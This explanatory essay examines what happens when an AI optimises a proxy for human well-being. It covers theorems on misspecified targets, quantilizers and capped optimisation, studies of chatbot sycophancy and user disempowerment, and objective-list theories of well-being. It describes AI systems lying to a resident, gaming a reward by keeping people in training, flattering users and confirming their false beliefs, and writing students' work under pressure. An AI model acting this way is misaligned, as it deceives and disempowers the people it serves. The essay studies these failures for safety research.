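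Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about optimising an incomplete target. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better, other things being equal. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are too limited for all of them to be high at once. The AI's target rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. They show that if the AI's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

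The proof is by contradiction. If the steward had finished optimizing and residents still had a little agency, it could take some of that agency away, put the effort it saved into satisfaction, and score higher, so it hadn't finished. The steward doesn't have to dislike agency for this to happen, because supporting agency takes effort and adds nothing to its score.

Reaching the floor isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor might be quite comfortable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for conditions under which it must be one. For any chosen level of value, they consider all the states of the world that resources allow and that are at least that good. They require this set to be compact, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops below the chosen level. They then prove that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if an ignored attribute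 has a low enough floor. This result holds for every target that leaves something out, but it fails if the set isn't compact.

They illustrate the model with a company that ranks posts on a social media feed. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but gives its algorithm only the first two. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops. In their example the same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the company picks.

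The philosopher Sven Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which people care equally about happiness and beauty, and start with 2 of each. An optimiser that maximises only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0. Beauty can't fall any further, so the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. The example satisfies the compactness condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than they were.

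The condition also excludes cases it ought to cover. No value function with a lower limit can satisfy it, and there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. The ten-unit town's value can't go below zero, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem doesn't apply to it, even though the steward produces the worst possible outcome.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when people currently have more than the minimum of some attribute the AI's target ignores, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When the condition holds, an AI that fully optimises its target will leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. The ten-unit town meets this condition at 2 and 8, because it starts with a value of 4 and every division without agency is worth 0.

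Whether a real town would meet Actual Balance is a moral question that no theorem can answer. Layard and De Neve could say that a town with no agency and a mean satisfaction of 10 would be a wonderful place, and that the council had left nothing out. The mathematics matters only to people who already think satisfaction isn't everything, and for them Actual Balance is a fairly modest assumption. The steward can still trade away some agency for more satisfaction. The assumption is only that losing all agency would be worse than changing nothing.

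The result also concerns the long run. Neth stresses that it doesn't establish how soon the damage begins, so pursuing an imperfect target could do good for years.

### Getting it almost right

Adding agency to the index may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI whose objective includes everything that matters can still go badly wrong if it trades those things off at the wrong rate. Suppose the council scores the steward on $2s+a$, where $s$ is satisfaction and $a$ is agency. Each unit the steward moves from agency to satisfaction gains two points and loses one, so it still chooses 10 units of satisfaction and 0 of agency.

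Cross and colleagues' theorem concerns the frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They assume that the achievable range of attributes is limited and that people always prefer more of each. If people would consider some state on the frontier terrible, there is a target that rises with every attribute they care about and still leads to that state. For example, a restaurant's AI whose target includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. Adding goods to an index therefore raises the question of how to combine them, which is a large part of the debate about lists of objective goods.

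The council might instead test the steward before putting it in charge, by describing possible futures for the town and checking that the steward and the residents value them alike. Cross and colleagues ask how strict such a test would have to be to exclude every catastrophic target. They call a target catastrophic if true value falls to its lowest possible level as the AI's power to optimise grows without limit, wherever the world starts and whatever optimisation method the AI uses.

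They begin with a world that has a finite number of states, $N$, each with a value from 0 to 1. The test guarantees that the AI and the humans disagree about no more than a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If people don't think all the states equally good, and regard none of them as perfect, a catastrophic target can pass whenever

$$\beta\geq\frac{1}{N}$$

A single disagreement about values can be enough to make an AI choose the worst outcome. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it will choose the crash every time. With a million states, it could be right about 999,999 of them and still choose the crash.

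If people regard some states as perfect, the test can be looser, because a catastrophic AI must also be wrong about each of those states. Otherwise it might choose one of them. With $P$ perfect states and at least three levels of value, the threshold becomes $(P+1)/N$.

In their continuous version, a catastrophic target can pass the test however strict it is. A state of the world is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and small changes in the world make only small changes in value. The human and AI value functions both cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The test draws states at random from a smooth spread of possibilities and requires the AI's values to be within $\alpha$ of the humans' except with a probability below $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that such a target exists for every positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by constructing one. They start with the human values and add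 a spike that reaches 1 at the worst state in the box, making it so thin that the test will almost never land on it. A sufficiently powerful optimiser will still find the spike, because the highest score is there.

This result shows that a nearly aligned target can be dangerous, but not how likely training is to produce one, so it doesn't prove that nearly aligned AI is doomed. The spike was built in deliberately. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the function isn't natural, and they expect that most natural targets passing a strict test would serve people well. Estimating the danger would take a theory of which targets training tends to produce, and they don't have one. A steward that agrees with residents about ten thousand randomly chosen futures might be perfectly safe, but the result shows that this test alone can't establish it.

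Designers could much more easily make a different small mistake, which is to reward a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a model in which the reward for the step is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, and the AI still never moves past the step. Suppose the council wants to encourage training only because it leads to jobs, and gives the steward 20 points when a resident starts a job and 1 point for each month a resident spends in training. If a resident who finds work stays away from the job centre for ten years, the steward earns 20 points over 120 months, or about 0.17 a month. It would earn 1 point a month by keeping her in training for ever.

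This failure needs special circumstances too. The steward must be able to keep people in training indefinitely, and a success must be followed by a long time with no further reward. Both conditions seem plausible for a job centre.

### Pushing less hard

In the ten-unit town, the steward does no harm if it stops at 5 and 5, so the council could in principle keep the index and limit how hard the steward tries to raise it. But the council would need to know where to set the limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, because that would require a precise description of the gap between the target and what people want. The paper adds that even a flawless index would leave a gap, because finite data and imperfect search prevent training from making a system pursue its written target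 exactly. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation.

Neth suggests watching for the turning point instead. The council lets the steward raise the index, stops it when life in the town starts getting worse, and writes a better index. The council needs to know only whether life is improving, which takes much less than a full theory of well-being. But a drop from 5 to 4.9 would be very hard to see. Harm can take years to appear, and a closed factory or a bad flu season, rather than the steward, could be causing a decline. The council also has to be able to switch the steward off.

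Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a more ambitious version leads to the best achievable state. In it, people keep changing the target to cover the attributes that matter most and least to them at the moment, and the AI trades what they care little about for what they care a lot about. The proof assumes that the AI leaves every other attribute unchanged. Neth objects that someone would have to measure how much each attribute matters at every stage, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

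Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't depend on noticing the harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer. The quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans human officials might propose, weighted by how likely they are to choose each one. It ranks these plans by how well they score on the target, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random.

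Let $\gamma(p)$ be the probability that an official would choose plan $p$, and let $c(p)$ be the harm it does, which is never less than zero. Keeping only the top fraction makes each surviving plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

$$\text{expected harm of the quantilizer}\;\leq\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_p\gamma(p)\,c(p)$$

The sum is the expected harm of leaving the decision to an official. On average, the quantilizer does at most ten times that much harm for $q=0.1$, and at most a hundred times for $q=0.01$. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

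Suppose officials in the ten-unit town are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. In 600 of them, 3 units of effort go to satisfaction and 7 to agency. In another 300, each gets 5 units, and in 99, satisfaction gets 6 and agency gets 4. The remaining plan puts all 10 units into satisfaction and none into agency. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ keeps the 100 plans with the most satisfaction, which are the 99 plans that give it 6 units and the disastrous plan that gives it all 10.

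| Who chooses | Average satisfaction | Average true value | Chance of 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official | 3.9 | 4.73 | 0.1% |
| A quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 6.0 | 4.85 | 1% |
| A maximiser | 10.0 | 0.00 | 100% |

The quantilizer is ten times as likely as an official to choose the disastrous plan, the most the bound allows, but still does slightly better than the official on average. The maximiser always chooses the disastrous plan. According to *When to use quantilization*, no other method scores higher on the target for a given limit on how much more likely each plan can become. At $q=1$ the quantilizer imitates the officials, and as $q$ shrinks it becomes more like a maximiser.

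How much usefulness the council gives up depends on how the benefits are spread across the plans. If the effects of 1,000 plans on mean satisfaction were spread evenly between 0 and 1 point, the top tenth would raise it by 0.95 on average, and the council would lose almost nothing. But if one plan would cure most of the town's depression and the others would barely help, the quantilizer would choose that plan only once in a hundred times. It also can't choose a plan that no official would ever think of, which may be the kind of plan the council bought the steward to find.

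The protection is of little use if ordinary officials already do a lot of damage, because the bound allows up to ten times as much. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Risks build up over many decisions too. If the steward made 100 separate choices with the odds in the table, it would have about a 63 percent chance of picking the disaster at least once, against about 10 percent for the officials. The council could instead have it choose one plan for the whole year, but then the steward couldn't respond to events.

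MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the base distribution, so it also matters whose plans count as normal. In the town's first year, the steward could learn this distribution from decades of decisions by human officials. After eight years, most of the recent decisions are its own, and a steward that kept updating its idea of a normal plan would gradually lose the method's protection.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study targets that reward outcomes and ignore how the AI brings them about. The council's index is such a target because it rewards the young woman's happiness and ignores the lie about the college. They argue that making such a target safe for a very capable AI would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Designers would have to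 identify safe outcomes and enough alternatives for when the AI can't achieve the first ones. For an AI that runs a company's software, they suggest this information could amount to millions or billions of terabytes.

That estimate rests on the basic model's strong assumption that learning one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other outcome. The paper relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are all equally good, and argues that the amount of information could still be enormous. Human values probably have more structure than that. For example, someone who knows that residents hate being locked in at dusk can guess that they would also hate it at noon.

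Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an AI with limited power to optimise. It chooses a distribution over policies, $P$, to maximise

$$\lambda\times\text{expected score}-D(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ is a harmless starting distribution built without knowledge of the world or of what people want, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $P$ has moved from it. The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. The AI stays near its starting point when $\lambda$ is close to zero and comes closer to pure maximising as $\lambda$ grows. Marklund and colleagues prove that even if people can convey only a tiny amount of information about what they want, some target and some positive $\lambda$ will do better than the starting point. This requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies might turn out better than others.

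This is another existence result, and it has the same gap as the pessimistic ones. It doesn't give the right $\lambda$ or show that the council's target is one of those that work. Developers already use rough versions of the idea, for example when they penalise a language model for moving too far from the model they started with, or stop training early. They have to find the right amount of optimisation pressure by trial and error, which is harder when each trial affects a whole town.

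Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an AI's capabilities also limits the good it can do. Limited optimisation doesn't correct the index either. If officials sometimes told applicants comforting lies that raised satisfaction, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could lie up to ten times as often as the officials did.

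## Do today's AI systems win approval while weakening people's judgement?

Companies already reward AI systems for pleasing people, in part by training them on some of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. Approval would be a fairly good target if people approved only of help that left them better able to run their own lives, but recent research suggests that they also approve of help that doesn't.

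### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of the question. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if a council wants to clear a forest and a resident asks a chatbot about the plan, the chatbot might wrongly convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment in her name that misstates her view.

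This definition concerns what happens to a person, not what she is able to do. Sharma and colleagues don't count someone as disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS, since she still knows where she is and goes where she wants. But the steward disempowered the young woman in the invented town as soon as she believed its lie about the college, however happy she later became.

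The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, about 60 percent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect users' privacy, they had other Claude models read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk.

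| Potential for | What happens | A severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI encourages false or unfounded beliefs | It confirms a user's suspicion that relatives and officials are plotting against him |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the AI decide what is right or good | It pronounces a partner "toxic", and the user ends the relationship |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that express values | It writes every message in a courtship, and the user sends them word for word |

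Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases were far more common in conversations about personal matters. They occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about health care, but less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for roughly 40 percent of use. The overall rate therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly talks to a chatbot about her marriage.

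Falsehoods usually started with a user's suspicion and seldom with Claude. Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built a larger theory on its agreement. Users who wanted moral verdicts asked for them directly, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. The risk was higher among users who were in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it.

### Potential and harm

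These figures measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she knows about her illness. A doctor could easily disempower her, but a good one doesn't. Similarly, a man who sends a letter that Claude wrote may be saying exactly what he means.

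The researchers did look for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most of those with distorted beliefs showed no regret, and some thanked Claude for helping them see the truth even after they had ended relationships or lost money.

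Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of harm are probably higher, since people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to the chat to say so. That is reasonable, but grading errors could also have inflated the measured rates. More than 95 percent of Opus's grades came within one level of a human's on the four-level scale, but that is a lenient test for something as rare as severe harm. If Opus wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the cases it graded as severe reality distortion. When Opus looked for users who treated the AI as their master, it also mistakenly flagged users who had ordered the AI to call *them* master.

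### What users approved of

The researchers also graded more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

When the conversation contained signs of actual harm, users who had adopted a distorted belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but users who had acted on Claude's wording or moral judgement and showed signs of regret gave far fewer. Approval seems to reflect only the harm that people notice, just as the council's satisfaction survey doesn't capture undiscovered lies.

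The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and only some users leave one. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. A frightened man, for example, might have preferred one that calmed him down.

Companies also don't usually train on raw clicks alone, and often rely on a preference model, which predicts people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to generate 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. Unlike users, who seem to prefer such answers, this preference model didn't favour them, but training a chatbot with it probably wouldn't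 eliminate them either.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the rise continued for months. Users were also asking about personal matters more often, but the share rose within those topics too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

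The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 people rate their conversations, 400 of them to complain about broken code, and 30 of the conversations are potentially disempowering. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the total falls to 700, and those same 30 conversations rise from 3 percent of it to 4.3 percent. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

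### Meaningful interactions and flattering answers

Companies have also had trouble using proxies for benefit, on a much larger scale. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", partly because research suggested that connecting with friends was better for people than scrolling passively. Facebook couldn't observe meaning, so it counted reactions, comments and shares, and gave a substantial comment many times the weight of a like, but people also comment a lot when they are angry. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Facebook's researchers had warned that the ranking rewarded outrage, and that political parties in Europe had told the company they were posting more attacks as a result. The documents show that comments were a poor measure of meaning, though they are better evidence about what spread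 than about how users' lives went.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them far too much. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its manner seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It discovered the mistake quickly because the flattery was blatant enough to become a public joke, and a model that agreed with people only slightly too often might have stayed in service.

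### Practice scores and exam scores

Schools often judge learning by how well students do their exercises, so they may approve of an AI tool that raises practice scores even if students learn less. Bastani and colleagues tested the effect of GPT-4, a model from 2023, in a trial with roughly 1,000 high-school students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did 48 percent better than the others while practising mathematics, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI.

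Bastani and colleagues also tried a version that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers. It largely removed the loss. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this doesn't mean the students learned more than they would have without AI.

Some later studies found similar effects. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues in 2026, people did better at mathematics and reading with AI help, but then gave up sooner and did worse on tasks without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and found that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. It covers a much longer period than any of the experiments, but nobody assigned the students to use AI, so other changes in their habits are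 harder to rule out.

Other trials found that AI helped students build skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes several that ended with a test taken without AI. They report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.4 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 66 percent of it.

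| Students | Help | Result on an unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000, high-school mathematics | Unrestricted GPT-4 | 17 percent lower |
| 572, Esperanto | Unrestricted ChatGPT | No difference (0.04) |
| 572, Esperanto | ChatGPT and brief advice on using it to learn | No difference (−0.12) |
| 95, construction engineering | AI assistant | Almost no difference (0.09) |
| 95, construction engineering | AI assistant and a structured way of prompting it | 0.86 higher |
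| Students of orthopaedics | ChatGPT | 0.40 higher |

In another trial, students who had used ChatGPT scored 0.52 higher on a surprise exam. Kestin and colleagues found that undergraduates learned more physics from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes, at least immediately afterwards. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM and approved most of its draft messages unchanged. The immediate results of that trial were also encouraging, but it didn't follow students long enough to show whether the gains lasted.

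The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that students learn from using AI when they still have to do the thinking themselves. This fits the GPT-4 tutor and the engineering trial, although 95 students is a small sample. It fits the Esperanto trial less well, because advice on how to learn with ChatGPT made no difference. Students can easily ignore advice under time pressure, so designing the tutor to withhold answers may work better than telling students not to ask for them. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54 percent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut to answers.

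### Chatbots and simulated people

A good trial can take months, and by then the model is often out of date. Researchers therefore also test chatbots on simulated users. *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), contains 3,000 short messages, 500 for each of six behaviours that the researchers think support people's agency. An AI model scores the replies. The revised version covers 25 models, including some from the summer of 2025, the most recent it tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus.

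| Behaviour | What the chatbot should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Find out what is missing from a vague request | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Help with an unusual value without steering the user away from it | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim that the user has repeated | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life choice to the user | 39% |
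| Encourage learning | Guide the user to an answer without giving it away | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33% |

Chatbots scored low on learning even though the simulated students explicitly asked them not to give the answer. A typical reply explained the method and then gave the answer anyway. On major decisions, chatbots typically expressed hesitation and then made a recommendation.

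Newer models weren't consistently better. Four of the latest scored between 62 and 81 percent on asking questions, which most older models hardly ever did. But Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 percent to between 12 and 24 percent in a single generation.

Some of the scoring is debatable. Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to test value manipulation without touching on politics or religion, so they invented users with preferences such as giving up money for the sake of palindromes. A chatbot loses marks for steering such a user towards the money, though a good friend might do the same. The researchers accept that people disagree about what agency requires, and they warn developers not to use the scores as targets.

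In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. They adapted 809 criteria from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks, including *HumanAgencyBench* and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which covers seven areas of life. For each criterion they created three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ran them with ten models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, in which one AI played the user and tried to make the model fail, and another judged the result.

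The models showed helpful behaviour in 68.7 percent of the tests for it and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1 percent of the tests for it. Their weakest area was supporting learning, where they showed helpful behaviour 45.9 percent of the time and avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3 percent of the time. They also did poorly on agency and purpose, at 56.0 and 43.9 percent.

The transcripts show how this happens. A simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and described it as "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent references, so it recognised one kind of academic dishonesty even though it had already done the student's thinking for them. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped a user weigh up a job offer in another city, but when the user became frustrated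 and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted it had been too certain.

The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 percent of the cases compared. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.667. With a 50 percent chance of agreeing by luck, the calculation is

$$\kappa=\frac{0.833-0.5}{1-0.5}\approx 0.667$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than luck. But the experts often disagreed with one another. On the four criteria that several of them judged, pairs of experts agreed between 44 and 73 percent of the time, and they agreed least about whether a chatbot had supported learning step by step. The area where the models did worst is therefore also one where experts find it hard to say what doing well would look like.

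The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second to Terra, another OpenAI model. Any favouritism towards OpenAI models would not easily explain the poor results on learning, though, because Luna itself got an F for promoting learning.

Simulation has other limits. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so the failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. Six turns are too few to show whether a person gradually loses a skill or comes to depend on a chatbot, and simulated students don't go on to sit an exam that would show what they had learned. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the models without the study modes that some companies build into their products. They stress that passing a test of supporting agency doesn't show that a model makes anyone more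 independent.

### Perhaps people want to defer

A more optimistic interpretation is that people like handing tasks over and often lose nothing by it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and they don't regard deference as a problem in itself. Children defer to their parents, and patients defer to their doctors. Someone who lets an AI write to the gas company is probably just saving time.

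There is some evidence that people stay in charge when they delegate. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study its usage data, and a Stanford group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of them, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it produced. Yet in more than half, they delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. The Stanford group chose its own questions and was free to publish unwelcome findings, but it relied on Claude to classify the conversations and couldn't read them to check.

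Who starts the delegation may also matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes research by Adam and colleagues, who found that people felt more in control and more satisfied when they chose to delegate a task than when the system took it over. But people can feel in control without being in control, and *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final say doesn't guarantee control either. For example, a resident may be free to reject the flat the steward offers her, but if she never sees another, the steward has made most of the decision.

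The argument that deference is harmless is strongest when people delegate actions. People can sensibly want someone else to write their letters. Users gave low ratings when they regretted acting on Claude's words, so many of the high ratings may well have come from people who were glad of the help. The argument is weakest for reality distortion, because hardly anyone wants to be wrong about whether their family is plotting against them. Yet users who had adopted distorted beliefs were still unusually likely to approve.

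Learning falls in between, because what students lose depends on what they wanted. A student who needs one statistics course to graduate may be happy never to understand regression. But a student who hopes to become an engineer can be just as pleased with the finished homework, and may not discover what they failed to learn until the exam. The invented town has no exam, so residents who let the steward find their jobs may never discover what they lost.

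## Would a list of objective goods make a better target?

The council could list what its residents stand to lose, such as knowledge, friendship and control over their own lives, and score the steward on each directly. It would then rely on an objective-list theory of well-being.

The best-known statement of the theory is *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). It gives examples of things that might be good or bad for people regardless of what they want. The good ones include knowledge, moral goodness and raising children well, and the bad include manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. With that list, the council could count the lie about the college against the steward even if the young woman never discovered it.

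Desire theorists can object to the lie too, but as Parfit pointed out, they think deception is bad for people because people don't want it, while objective-list theorists think people don't want it because it is bad for them. This difference matters when a steward can influence what people want. If it brought up a generation of residents who didn't mind being lied to, a simple desire theory would give the council no reason to think the lies made the residents worse off.

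Some desires seem to be a poor guide to what is good for a person, even when the person knows all the facts. Parfit borrowed John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and supposed that the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics instead. On a desire theory, counting grass could still be the better life for him. Many people will find that hard to accept, though Parfit didn't say which theory was right.

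### What is on the list, and why

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes theories of which things are good for people from theories of why they are good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong actions, while the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them explains why they are wrong. The desire theory explains what makes things good without listing them. Hedonism is a list with one entry. What critics dislike in longer lists is also true of hedonism, which implies that pleasure is good for an ascetic who does everything he can to avoid it.

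A council can use a list of objective goods without agreeing on why the items are good. A Catholic councillor and an atheist one could both vote to include friendship. But they may later need to agree on why friendship is good, when they have to decide whether a resident's attachment to a chatbot counts as friendship.

The legal philosopher John Finnis named seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). *The Good of Play in John Finnis’s Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes them as the starting points of all practical deliberation. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice, 2013) includes autonomy in its list.

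| Philosopher | Good things | Running one's own life |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty | Loss of liberty is among the bad things |
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness, religion | Partly covered by practical reasonableness, or using one's own intelligence to decide how to live |
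| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | Left open |
| Rice | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure | On the list |

No single good appears by name on all four lists. Parfit and Rice were giving examples, so the lists probably disagree less than they seem to, but a council would still have to choose.

Perfectionists try to explain what the goods have in common. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes a broad sense of "perfectionism", which covers any theory that lists such goods, from a narrow sense, in which human nature makes them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of rationality, which perfectionists often think people should develop because it is essential to being human.

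This depends on what human nature is. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka defined it as the properties that are essential to humans and that depend on their being living things. He argued that this definition leaves out trivial and repellent properties. Defining human nature as whatever sets humans apart could include repellent ones, since humans may be the only animals that commit fraud.

On a view like this, the council should worry about a man of 25 whose steward has always made his plans, because he has hardly used his capacity for rational choice. But human nature explains some goods better than others, since it isn't obvious which essential human property someone develops by enjoying a hot bath.

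Hurka would also object to the council using his theory this way because, as von Kriegstein notes, he has repeatedly argued against using concepts like well-being at all. Prinzing, however, treats perfectionism as a theory of well-being in *Explanatory perfectionism*, and argues that it is best understood as explaining why certain things are good for people. A council that accepted this view could both list goods and explain why they are on the list.

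### Goods that leave people cold

Suppose the council lists the appreciation of beauty, and the steward books every resident a monthly trip to a gallery. One resident is a plumber who has always found paintings dull, and it is hard to see what he gains from the trips. Fletcher quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who thought that an account of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to appeal to the person.

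Fletcher replies by listing only goods that people can't have without caring about something. Friendship involves affection, and achieving something involves having aimed at it. The plumber therefore can't receive any of Fletcher's six goods while completely indifferent. Fletcher thinks this captures what is attractive about desire theories without implying that everything people want is good for them.

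The reply doesn't cover every list. A list that includes knowledge still faces Railton's objection, because people can know a great deal about things that bore them. Parfit described a view that would answer the objection more generally. On this view, people benefit from both having the listed goods and strongly wanting them. Knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty have little or no value for someone who doesn't want them, and pleasure in many things outside the list has no value either.

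The steward would find this harder to satisfy than either a happiness score or a plain list. It couldn't do well by teaching residents to be content with less, or by supplying goods that nobody wanted. But it could try to change what they want. It might teach the plumber to love paintings, as a good art teacher might. It might also use the kind of unnoticed influence found in the experiments with slanted writing assistants. He would then be a victim of manipulation, which Parfit counted among the bad things.

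### Is the list arbitrary?

A resident might ask why friendship is on the list and fame isn't. Fletcher answers that every theory of well-being rests on some claim that its defenders can't explain further. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, and Layard and De Neve thought it self-evident that feelings matter. Desire theorists have the same difficulty explaining why it is good for people to get what they want. Rice adds that there is no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with only one basic good.

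This is a fair reply to other philosophers, but a council that adopts a list of seven goods still has more to defend than one that adopts hedonism. It has to justify seven entries instead of one, along with everything it left out and how much each good counts.

Fletcher does offer a way to test entries. Suppose two people have exactly the same goods, and one then gets something extra. If that person now seems better off, the extra thing may belong on the list. The council could test bad things the same way. Suppose two women have the same jobs near their sisters and are equally happy and healthy. The college really did turn one of them down, while the steward falsely told the other that it had. Anyone who thinks the deceived woman's life has gone worse has some evidence that deception is bad for people in itself.

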